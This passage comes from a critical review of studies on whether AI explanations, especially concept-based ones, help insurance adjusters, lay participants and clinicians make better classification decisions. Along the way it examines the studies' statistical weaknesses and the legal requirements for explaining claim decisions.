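Kenny and Shah recruited eight full-time claims adjusters from a global insurance company. Each read eight real accident statements and classified them as liable, not liable or split. For four of the statements, the adjuster also saw the model's prediction and the highlighted sentence behind its most relevant concept. Two groups of adjusters had AI help on opposite halves of the set, so each statement appeared with help for one group and without it for the other. The adjusters completed the survey online during working hours, in one sitting.

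| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per statement | 110.4 seconds | 123.5 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Wrong classifications | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Kenny and Shah conclude that the model improved adjusters' speed and gave them "appropriate confidence" compared with working unaided. The study's strengths are that it used real statements and tested adjusters, whereas most experiments of this kind use laypeople who have never handled a claim. But the conclusions go well beyond what eight people and 64 classifications can support.

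### Did the adjusters work faster?

Five adjusters were faster with the AI and three were slower. If the AI made no difference and each adjuster were equally likely to be faster or slower, at least five of the eight would be faster 36% of the time. The average times with and without the AI differ by 13 seconds, which is less than the stated uncertainty in either average (about 15 seconds with the AI and 30 seconds without it). Kenny and Shah report no direct test of whether the AI saved time.

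The significant result they do report compares the five adjusters who got faster with the three who got slower (*t*(6) = 3.59, *p* < 0.02). Sorting people by an outcome and then testing whether the groups differ on that outcome will nearly always find a difference. Imagine eight adjusters whose times change by these amounts when they get the AI, in seconds:

−40, −30, −20, −10, +10, +20, +30, +40

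The average change is exactly zero, but the four people who got faster average −25 and the four who got slower average +25. A *t*-test comparing the two groups gives *t*(6) = 5.48 and *p* < 0.002. If the AI has no effect and people's changes follow a bell curve around zero, splitting eight people this way typically gives a *t* of around 4, so the pilot's 3.59 is about what chance alone would produce.

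Kenny and Shah had predicted that some adjusters would speed up and others would slow down. This doesn't make the test more convincing, because almost any result would have fitted the prediction. Even if the highlights had no effect, the chance that all eight adjusters would change in the same direction was under 1%.

The adjusters may not differ in how they respond to AI, because each one reviewed different statements with the AI than without it. If one half of the set happened to contain longer statements, the AI would seem to slow down the group that had its help on that half and speed up the other group. This effect cancels out when the groups are averaged but remains in individual adjusters' results. Kenny and Shah suggest identifying in advance the people who benefit from the AI, which would first require showing that the same people benefit on a second set of statements.

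If the 13-second difference is real, adjusters may have understood the statements faster or read less of them. An adjuster who trusted the highlight could skip the rest of the statement. In the pilot this would have done no harm, because every statement had a clear answer. Kenny and Shah told adjusters that liability might be split, but chose four statements in which the insured driver was fully liable and four in which she wasn't liable at all. They included no split-liability cases, where a single highlighted sentence is most likely to mislead.

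### Did they become more confident?

Confidence rose for three adjusters, fell for three and stayed the same for two. Kenny and Shah again compare those who went up with those who went down, and report *t*(4) = 3.59 and *p* = 0.094. These numbers don't match, because a *t* of 3.59 with four degrees of freedom gives a *p* of about 0.02, while a *p* of 0.094 corresponds to a *t* of about 2.2. The *t*-value is the same as the one for time, so it may be a copying error. Even with correct numbers, the comparison would be circular, like the one for time.

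The rise from 6.4 to 6.5 also depends on a decision about one answer. An adjuster gave a confidence of 1 on the last statement, having never gone below 6 before, and Kenny and Shah excluded that score as an outlier. It may well have been a slip. But each adjuster's average covers only four statements, so putting the score back would lower the overall average for its condition by between 0.16 and 0.19. If the statement came with AI help, confidence would be slightly lower with the AI than without it. If it came without, the apparent benefit would more than double. (They also excluded one response time more than ten times as long as any other, presumably because the adjuster had been distracted.)

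The adjusters gave only one wrong answer, which is far too few to show whether the explanations gave them appropriate confidence. Testing this requires checking whether confidence rises when people are right and falls when they are wrong. Kenny and Shah call the confidence appropriate because the adjusters were nearly always right, but that also means they had almost no chance to be overconfident.

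### Could they have accepted a mistake?

The adjusters were right every time without help, so the pilot could not have shown that the highlights improve decisions. It might still have shown that the highlights make decisions worse, but only if the AI was sometimes wrong.

Kenny and Shah don't report how many of the predictions were correct. The only mistake came from an adjuster who rejected a correct prediction, classifying a statement as "split" when the right answer was "liable", while everyone else agreed with the AI. If any prediction was wrong, every adjuster who saw it must have overruled it, and the paper doesn't mention that happening. Most likely, all the predictions were correct. If so, the pilot couldn't measure over-reliance, because the adjusters had no wrong predictions to accept.

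If this model is right 60.75% of the time in ordinary use, the chance of eight correct predictions in a row is 0.6075⁸, or about 2%. It may do better on clear-cut cases such as these, but an insurer would still have to expect many wrong predictions, each with the best-matching sentence highlighted to support it. The insurer would mainly want to know whether adjusters would notice the errors, and how much time they would lose working out what was wrong. Kenny had reason to be concerned about this, because his earlier work with Ford, Quinn and Keane found that showing people similar examples made a classifier's errors seem "less incorrect".

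The adjuster who made the mistake was also the slowest with the AI. Kenny and Shah take this as a sign that distrust of AI slows people down. The adjuster could equally have read carefully, given some weight to the other driver's conduct and reached a different view, which the instructions allowed.

The pilot had no prediction-only condition, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the concept or the highlight helped. Kenny and Shah argue that small, expensive studies cannot divide their participants into many conditions. But they could have kept two conditions by replacing the unaided one, so that each adjuster saw four statements with only the prediction and four with the prediction and the highlight. The sample would still have been too small for a firm answer, but the two conditions would have differed only in the explanation.

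### What insurers do with explanations

Outside experiments, insurers disagree about whether the person reviewing a claim should see the AI's reasons. Van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues (2023) interviewed five experts from four Dutch organisations for *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*. These insurers use AI mainly to sort claims by how suspicious they look. A claims handler checks the suspicious ones and passes them to a fraud investigator if something seems wrong.

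At one insurer, the handler sees a risk rating of high, medium or low and three to five lines of explanation in plain language. The explanation might mention an unusual price, or an address that also appears in another claim. The company's data scientists write these lines from the output of SHAP and LIME, two common feature attribution methods, because handlers found the charts confusing. The lines are close to concept-based explanations in form, since they refer to things the handler can recognise and check.

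Another organisation withholds such details. Its ethicist told van den Berg and colleagues that seeing all the factors might bias investigators, so they get the file and start from scratch. They still know that the system flagged the claim, so they aren't entirely unbiased, but they can't simply look for evidence that confirms the AI's reason. The insurer that does give reasons has similar worries and trains its handlers to keep looking for kinds of fraud the model doesn't detect.

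Neither company appears to have measured which approach led to better decisions. Van den Berg and colleagues list the effect of explanations on decision-making as an open question and note that all their interviewees were managers or senior staff, who might not know how handlers use the system day to day.

van den Berg and colleagues also draw attention to a problem raised in earlier work on fraud detection. Explanations for false alarms look much like explanations for real fraud, because the model put both in the same category for similar reasons. The same is true of a highlighted sentence. A wrong prediction of "liable" comes with whichever sentence most resembles an admission of fault, so it can look just as well supported as a correct one. The earlier work suggests using a second model trained specifically to tell false alarms from real ones.

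Some of these companies have already accepted lower accuracy. One insurer's head of anti-fraud said that it was better to miss some fraud than to be less ethical or less explainable. At another organisation, a student tested neural networks for detecting fraud. The staff found the results interesting but didn't adopt the networks because nobody understood why they selected certain features. Kenny and Shah similarly argue that losing a few points of accuracy with their own model will often be acceptable if the alternative is a model the insurer can't use at all.

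Employees can also use an AI system in ways its designers didn't plan for. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), a case study from insurance, argues that current approaches to designing and evaluating explainable AI do too little to catch and manage such behaviour.

Highlighted evidence could become circular if adjusters use the system in unplanned ways. Suppose an adjuster notices that the system responds well to the phrase "ran a red light" and adds it to a file. The system may later highlight those words as the reason for its prediction, and another adjuster reviewing the claim would take them as evidence from the accident, although they came from a colleague. Showing who wrote the highlighted sentence could reduce this risk. Adjusters may also look at highlights less carefully on a busy day than they did in the pilot, where they spent about two minutes on each statement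 and knew that researchers were studying them.

Insurers are also turning to models that are harder to inspect. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some organisations have built commercial general-purpose language models into their work despite limited visibility into what those models generate. Kenny and Shah designed their method for models that classify text, and say it might need several changes to work with models that generate text. A general-purpose model can easily name an approved reason for its verdict, but the verdict need not depend on that reason.

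### What the law requires

European motor insurers must give claimants reasons whether or not they use AI. Under the EU's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), which remains in force with later amendments, member states must require an insurer to respond within three months of receiving an injured person's claim. If the insurer doesn't contest liability and the damages have been quantified, it must make a reasoned offer. If it denies liability, or liability hasn't been clearly determined, it must give a reasoned reply to the points in the claim. The official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists this among the minimum requirements for settling claims.

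The directive covers the answer the claimant receives and doesn't prescribe how the insurer's software makes predictions, though general rules on data protection and AI may add further duties. A concept such as "insured driver not liable" with one highlighted sentence would be a poor reply to someone who had raised several points about the accident. An adjuster could start from the highlight but would still have to write the reasons.

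Dutch insurers have an additional duty under their trade association's ethical framework, which binds its members but isn't a law. Van den Berg and colleagues explain that customers can always ask for human intervention and for an explanation of an AI system's result. An insurer also has to consider how it will explain a system's results before using the system. This gives handlers a practical reason to understand the AI's output, since they may have to tell a customer why the company wants more information.

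In the United States, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have set much more detailed rules for human review. The bill would have barred insurers from reducing or denying a claim solely on the basis of an AI system. A qualified human professional would have had to analyse the facts of the claim and the policy terms independently of any AI, and also check the AI's output for accuracy. The House passed the bill on 5 March 2026, and it died in the Senate's rules committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

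The adjusters in the pilot read statements with the prediction and a highlighted sentence already on the screen, which would hardly count as independent analysis. To meet such a standard, an insurer could have adjusters record their own verdict before seeing the AI's prediction and its evidence. That would give up most of the time the AI might save, but it would leave a record of every case in which the AI changed an adjuster's mind.

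## Do reviewers decide better when they see, or can correct, the concepts?

Unlike the adjuster pilot, the two experiments by Bogani and colleagues had a label-only group. They were also much larger, with 705 people whom the researchers recruited online in the UK. Each person worked under one of four conditions:

- **No AI:** just the item to classify.
- **Label only:** the item and the AI's prediction.
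- **Concepts shown:** the prediction and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the rest.
- **Concepts correctable:** the same display, but clicking a box switched that concept on or off and updated the prediction.

Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The AI was right on eight of the ten, and the instructions warned that it could make mistakes. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

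In the first experiment, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Most people have some practice at this, but applying the concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", took judgement. Two of the researchers labelled the emails themselves and initially agreed on only 74% of the labels. In the second experiment, 342 people classified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Few people can tell the two apart, but the concepts were features anyone can see, such as a striped chest, and the researchers initially agreed on 90% of the labels.

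Participants saw the emails without sender addresses. Many phishing emails can be recognized by a suspicious address, and the model had no concept for it, so participants could have ignored the AI and relied on the address. Removing it makes sense in an experiment about concepts, but people who check emails at work would have the address and might need the concepts less.

### Overall accuracy

| | No AI | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts correctable |
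|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, all three groups that had AI did significantly better than the group without it, while with sparrows only the two concept groups did. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either experiment, so the sparrow result doesn't show that concepts help more than the label alone.

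The experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. When the published estimates for both tasks are combined, showing the concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.24 compared with showing the label alone (95% interval roughly 0.99 to 1.57). If people are right 80% of the time with the label alone, they would be right about 83% of the time with the concepts, and plausibly anywhere from 80% to 86%.

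### Did the concepts expose the AI's mistakes?

The most encouraging result is that people who saw the concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails that the AI got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047 after a correction for multiple comparisons). The two groups did about equally well on the emails that the AI got right. A good explanation should have this effect, but it is hard to see in the overall figures, because a gain of 13 points on a fifth of the emails adds less than three points to the total.

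However, people without any AI did about as well on these emails as those who saw the concepts. The wrong label had misled people, and seeing the concepts seems to have cancelled that effect. The group that could correct concepts saw the same boxes, but its advantage over the label-only group was smaller and not significant.

The sparrow experiment did not replicate the result. The table shows accuracy in that experiment separately for birds the AI got right and birds it got wrong. In the second row, only the 60% is a published figure. The others are calculated from the overall accuracies and could be off by up to five points because of rounding.

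| Sparrows | No AI | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| AI wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

All three kinds of AI support helped people when the AI was right and seem to have hurt them when it was wrong. The differences in the second row are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that showing the concepts helped people notice when the AI had misidentified a sparrow. The concepts may have made the prediction more convincing.

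The concept groups also had an advantage unrelated to explaining predictions. Before the sparrow task, everyone saw three example pictures of each species, but only the concept groups got a list of six features, which told them, for instance, that a striped chest points to a Savannah sparrow. This list could have helped even if the blue and grey boxes had been random. The email instructions also told the concept groups which features suggest fraud. Giving the label-only group the same information would have shown how much the model's detections added.

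Wrong concepts can also make people doubt a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked at birds the AI had identified correctly. Among people who could only see the concepts, each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 28%. There was no such drop among people who could correct the concepts. The two trends differed significantly (*p* = 0.042), though neither was significant by itself. If the effect is real, letting people correct a wrong concept may keep them from dismissing the prediction because of it.

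Concepts did not make people significantly more confident than the label did, and overall trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

### The people who used the corrections

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). The table shows how the two groups used the correction feature.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
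|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detected concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correctly detected concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where people changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |

In both experiments, people were more likely to change a concept if it was wrong, but they left at least two-thirds of the wrong ones alone. Most of the email concepts were detected correctly, so the published averages imply that over half of people's changes to them were to correct ones. Changing a concept made no measurable difference to accuracy with emails, but people were significantly more accurate on the sparrows where they had changed something.

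When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed a concept, accuracy in the correctable sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (*p* = 0.049). This comparison is the main support for their conclusion that correctable concepts can work better than a plain prediction.

Self-selection is a problem here, because people who click on the boxes may be more careful and would have done better with any display. The published figures imply that those who never clicked got about 77% right. They had seen the same information as the concepts-shown group, which got 82%, so they were probably less careful than average. The label-only group must have included less careful people too, but it had no boxes to click, so nobody could identify and exclude them.

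Suppose the corrections have no effect and about a third of every group is careless. If careful people get 82% right and careless ones 73%, each group averages 79%. Removing the careless people from just one group raises its average to 82%, a three-point advantage that the corrections didn't cause.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because leaving out the people who never clicked brought no comparable improvement in the email experiment. Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. Leaving those people out raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to the label-only group, from 1.15 to 1.41 with emails (about 23%) and from 1.39 to 1.89 with sparrows (about 36%). The email group therefore improved too, but not enough to reach significance. Care may also matter more when people compare unfamiliar birds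 than when they read emails.

A comparison within the same people gives better evidence that correcting concepts helps. Among participants who changed at least one concept during the sparrow task, the odds of a correct answer were 2.9 times as high on the birds where they made a change as on the others. The analysis allows for some people being more accurate and some birds being easier, so the difference can't be explained by careful people making more changes. But people may have looked harder at some pictures and changed concepts on those, which could also explain the difference.

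It also makes sense that corrections would help more with sparrows. When all six concepts had their labelled values, the model named the right species for all 59 test photographs, so a person who can see the features can get a reliable answer by correcting the concepts. The email model was 93% accurate with the labelled concepts, but its users had to judge whether an email had an "operational tone".

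It is less clear that corrections help people catch the AI's mistakes. Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement from 83% to 86% mainly to birds the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. Accuracy rose only from 89% to 91% on birds the AI got right, but there were four times as many of these, so they added 1.6 points to the overall improvement, while the birds it got wrong added 1.0. People who used the corrections did significantly better than the label-only group only on birds the AI got right (*p* = 0.031).

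Exclusions were also uneven across the sparrow groups. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email experiment. Of the 196 who failed at least one check, 130 had no AI, 38 saw only the label, 19 saw the concepts and nine could correct them. The researchers suspect that people without AI were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions in the checks. If the checks removed careless people, they removed more from the label-only group than from the concept groups, which would have made the concepts look less helpful than they were.

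The researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, to keep the groups the same size. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

A future experiment could avoid the self-selection problem by requiring a random half of the participants to check every concept before they answer. The analysis would include everyone in that half, whether or not they would have checked the concepts on their own.

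### Skin lesions

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested corrections with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs of skin lesions and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It was right about 70% of these photographs. The clinicians could adjust each concept with a slider from 0 to 1, and the prediction updated as they moved it. Half of them also saw heatmaps.

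The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. None of them worked without AI or with the label alone, so we can't tell from this figure whether the model or its concepts helped. Those with heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time and those without 75.0%, a difference of only four correct answers out of 60.

Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 corrections, and two of them made almost 60. Only 14 corrections changed the model's prediction. Clinicians who made corrections were right about as often as those who didn't (78.6% vs. 78.0%).

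The clinicians agreed with the model's original prediction 65.6% of the time when they made corrections and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Since the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues argue that making corrections helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy, and that people who made none trusted it too much.

The figures don't support this. The percentages and their error margins correspond to 21 of 32 cases with corrections and 72 of 88 without, so the comparison is between cases rather than between people. Clinicians have more reason to check and correct the model's concepts when they already think it is wrong about a lesion. If disagreement prompts corrections in this way, the same pattern would appear even if the sliders had no effect on anyone's judgement. Clinicians could also agree with the model about as often as it is right, yet still agree with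 it in cases where it is wrong.

In Furby and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed with the model's final prediction 65.6% of the time after corrections, the same as before. The paper also reports that agreement rose to 78.1%, but that figure counts agreement with any prediction the model displayed for a case. There were only two possible diagnoses, so once a correction had changed the prediction, the clinician's answer was bound to match one of the predictions displayed.

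### Blackjack

In the second experiment by Furby and colleagues, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. The model suggested moves in all but the first game. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers judged each move against a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the scores.

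Half the participants used a model that was right 98.9% of the time in testing. The others used one with an accuracy of 81.3%, which the researchers had trained on a deck with differently styled aces and sevens so that it would misread the cards in the experiment. Within each half, 13 people saw only the suggested move, 13 also saw the concepts, 13 could correct them, and 13 could correct them and also saw heatmaps. Unlike the study with clinicians, this one can compare concepts with the label alone:

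| | Label only | Concepts shown |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The paper reports that concepts significantly improved accuracy (*p* = 0.042), but its abstract reports no significant increase in accuracy, only that people agreed with the model more. The abstract therefore leaves out the paper's most favourable result for concepts, though a reader who saw only the *p*-value would probably make too much of it.

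That *p*-value comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction only. If the difference falls in that direction, the *p*-value is half what a two-tailed test would give. This is legitimate if researchers choose the direction before seeing the data and would ignore a difference the other way. It seems doubtful that Furby and colleagues met these conditions. They tested whether corrections went with less agreement among the clinicians but with more agreement among the Blackjack players, and each time the direction they tested matched the result.

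The paper reports ten *p*-values and mentions no adjustment for multiple tests. Five are significant, all between 0.03 and 0.042. A two-tailed test would double these values, putting all five above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The gain with concepts could also come from people following the model more often, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right. Concepts raised people's agreement with the more accurate model from 79.8% to 84.5%, and with the less accurate one from 70.4% to 73.9%. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the moves the model got wrong, where better judgement would show.

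Of the 52 people who could correct concepts, 23 made a total of 243 corrections, which changed the suggested move 29 times. People who made corrections were not significantly more accurate than those who could have but didn't (*p* = 0.195). They agreed with the model's final suggestion 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for its first. The researchers treat agreement as a measure of trust and warn that corrections can lead to too much trust. But a player can also move the sliders until the model suggests the move she already had in mind, in which case her agreement doesn't show whether she trusts it.

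### Better concepts without better predictions

In both of their experiments, Furby and colleagues found that corrections often made the concepts more accurate but usually left the model's prediction no better or made it worse. This can happen even though the model computes its prediction from the concepts. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model predicts melanoma whenever the total score of its concepts is above zero. When shown a melanoma, it misses an irregular border and wrongly detects a dark colour and a scaly surface.

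| Concept | Detected | True value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Dark colour | 1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Scale | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |

A clinician now corrects the concepts one at a time:

| Corrected so far | Concepts right | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | Melanoma |
| Scale | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | Melanoma |
| Scale and dark colour | 2 of 3 | −1.0 | Harmless |
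| All three | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | Melanoma |

Correcting "scale" leaves the diagnosis unchanged because the concept has a small weight. Correcting "dark colour" makes the diagnosis wrong, even though two of the three concepts are now right, because that error had been making up for the missed border. Verghese and colleagues also found, in simulations with bird photographs, that correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction wrong, and they point out that people can't be expected to check every concept in a model that may have hundreds.

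Corrections also can't help much when the prediction is already right. The more accurate Blackjack model was almost never wrong, so changing its output nearly always made it worse. With the less accurate model, corrections either raised the accuracy of its suggestions or left it unchanged.

Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes made in Blackjack, and 45 of the clinicians' 93, as adjustments rather than attempts to fix an error. In these, people set a slider to an intermediate value or moved the same one repeatedly, often to see how the model would respond. This can teach them how the model works, but it can also leave the concepts worse than before.

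A model's prediction may also depend on information that bypasses its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared designs that let through different amounts of this information. The less a model could bypass its concepts, the more right corrections helped it and wrong ones hurt it. A model that can't easily bypass its concepts would therefore be more useful to a reviewer who judges concepts well, but more dangerous with one who doesn't. Concept leakage can also make a right correction harmful, as it did in the robot experiments, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same risk.

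### What perfect corrections would achieve

Most evidence for concept correction comes from simulations in which a computer replaces wrong concepts with the right ones. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) did this for cancer images, using models trained with concept labels for a tenth of the cases. Even though the corrections were always right, the benefit ranged from negligible to large. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules in lung scans.

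We don't know whether reviewers decide better when they see or can correct the concepts. Participants in the sparrow study changed only a third of the wrong concepts, though they had just six to check and all were visible in the picture. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls perfect corrections an ideal scenario, because people also misjudge some concepts. It describes a model that learns when to leave a concept, or the final decision, to a person and when to rely on its own estimate.

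Developers can also train models so that corrections do less harm, but this may make the corrections less useful. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the two effects. They measure a model's error by its loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Some corrections raise the loss and others lower it, so on average

loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

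Suppose harmful corrections raise one model's loss by 0.10 and useful ones lower it by 0.30, while for a second model the figures are 0.04 and 0.12. The second model looks safer only because it responds less to whatever the reviewer does. Corrections reduce its loss by a net 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the first model.

Lai, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. They simulated corrections to six features that radiologists use to describe a lesion, such as its margin and orientation. They then compared training that minimised the average loss over the possible corrections to each image with training that minimised the worst loss. Training for the worst case reduced harm, but it reduced useful gain by more in all 21 comparisons across three collections of images.

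They also re-examined the penalty that Verghese and colleagues had proposed for harmful corrections to bird concepts. It reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts but also raised the loss for all 80, and nearly all of that increase was present before any corrections. Harm is the amount by which a correction makes a prediction worse, so a model whose predictions start out worse can score well on it. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors to correct should check how accurate the predictions are after correction, as well as how often corrections make them worse.

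### How large a benefit is likely?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explanations from explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. It expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% interval |
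|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit of explained predictions therefore seems to come from the predictions themselves. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is plausible when people classify ten items each, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is a little over one point of accuracy. Bogani and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference of two or three points between concepts and the label alone, but this is easily compatible with the smaller figure.

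Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high, because it includes studies with a high risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The average advantage over AI alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

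The kind of explanation made no significant difference (*p* = 0.49). The average gain over AI alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the lack of a significant difference is not good evidence that all three work equally well. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type alone. The sparrow result would be consistent with this idea, since people could check the concepts in the picture.

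The meta-analysis had no category for concept-based explanations, so it doesn't show how well they work. It does give a reason to expect a small effect until there is better evidence. Concepts might work better than feature attributions because people can dispute and correct them, but experiments have not yet established this.

Recent experiments with other kinds of explanations, mostly written by language models, had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased appropriate reliance by only two to four percentage points. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations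 led people to agree with the AI more often, but much of the added agreement was with wrong predictions.

If concepts improve decisions by about as much as the average explanation, an experiment would need around 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from label-only support. Bogani and colleagues had about 90 per group, and Furby and colleagues had 26 Blackjack players with concepts and 26 with the label alone. Experiments this small can detect a large benefit but will usually miss a small one. If they find a significant gain, it is likely to be an overestimate, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

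## What do medical specialists do with explanations in their own vocabulary?

Medicine offers the best evidence so far on professional reviewers, partly because doctors already work with named concepts. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma looks for criteria such as "grey patterns" or "polymorphous vessels". An AI system's explanations can use the same terms, whereas Kenny and Shah needed an insurance expert to define their concepts. Medicine also usually has a reference diagnosis, such as a pathologist's finding from a removed mole, so researchers know which predictions were wrong and which doctors accepted them.

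In one study, 12 clinicians could correct a skin-lesion model's concepts, but they never worked with the model's label alone. Two larger melanoma studies, with 116 and 76 participants, did include a label-only condition for comparison.

### A melanoma model that counts criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe a system that tells melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in magnified photographs of the skin. They built it in four steps:

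1. They listed ten criteria for melanoma and eight for nevi, drawing on established features and dermatologists' feedback.
2. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They knew each diagnosis, chose the criteria that explained it and outlined where each one appeared.
3. The researchers trained a network to detect the criteria in the right places by minimising

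   criteria error + 10 × (1 − overlap)

   where overlap compares the network's heatmap for each criterion with the dermatologists' outline.
4. The system predicts melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, and otherwise a nevus.

This is a concept bottleneck model with a very simple final step. A doctor who sees two melanoma criteria and rejects one knows that the prediction no longer holds. The system was also about as accurate as an ordinary network, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi identified correctly) of 81% against 80%. Basing predictions on named criteria therefore didn't reduce accuracy, whereas the accident model's explanations did.

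The display lists the detected criteria, shows whether the evidence for them is strong or weak, and outlines the relevant part of the lesion. Two dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the lesion and made them keep switching between images.

A weakness of the annotations is that the dermatologists already knew the diagnosis when they chose criteria. The network therefore learned how experts justify a diagnosis, which may differ from how they reach one.

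### More confidence, but little more accuracy

The 116 clinicians who completed the study were nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Most diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its criteria. One of the 15 was a repeat, and half of the other 14 were melanomas.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with criteria |
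|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six points. Adding the criteria raised it by less than one further point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34). With the criteria, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

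Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw its criteria, but there is no sign that they became more selective about which predictions they accepted. Based on the published figures, agreement with correct predictions rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 80% to 82%, while agreement with wrong ones rose by almost five. The increase for wrong predictions was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from a drop of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a substantial increase in over-reliance is possible.

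Chanda and colleagues report that the criteria increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. But on the ten-point scales, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, increases of between 3% and 4%. The published percentages appear to be averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that inflates increases. If a doctor's trust goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though her average trust is unchanged.

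The doctors also always saw the explained predictions last, so they may have grown more confident just because they had done the task twice before. A study that gave half the doctors the explanations first could separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

Diagnostic accuracy also differs somewhat from the quality of the final decision. Participants could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A doctor who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore marked wrong, even though she had chosen to remove the lesion.

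### Did doctors trust the system more when it gave their reasons?

In the first phase, clinicians had chosen criteria from the same list to explain their own diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues could therefore compare each doctor's reasons with the system's:

overlap = 2 × shared criteria / (doctor's criteria + system's criteria)

If a doctor names three criteria and the system two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical lists give 1.

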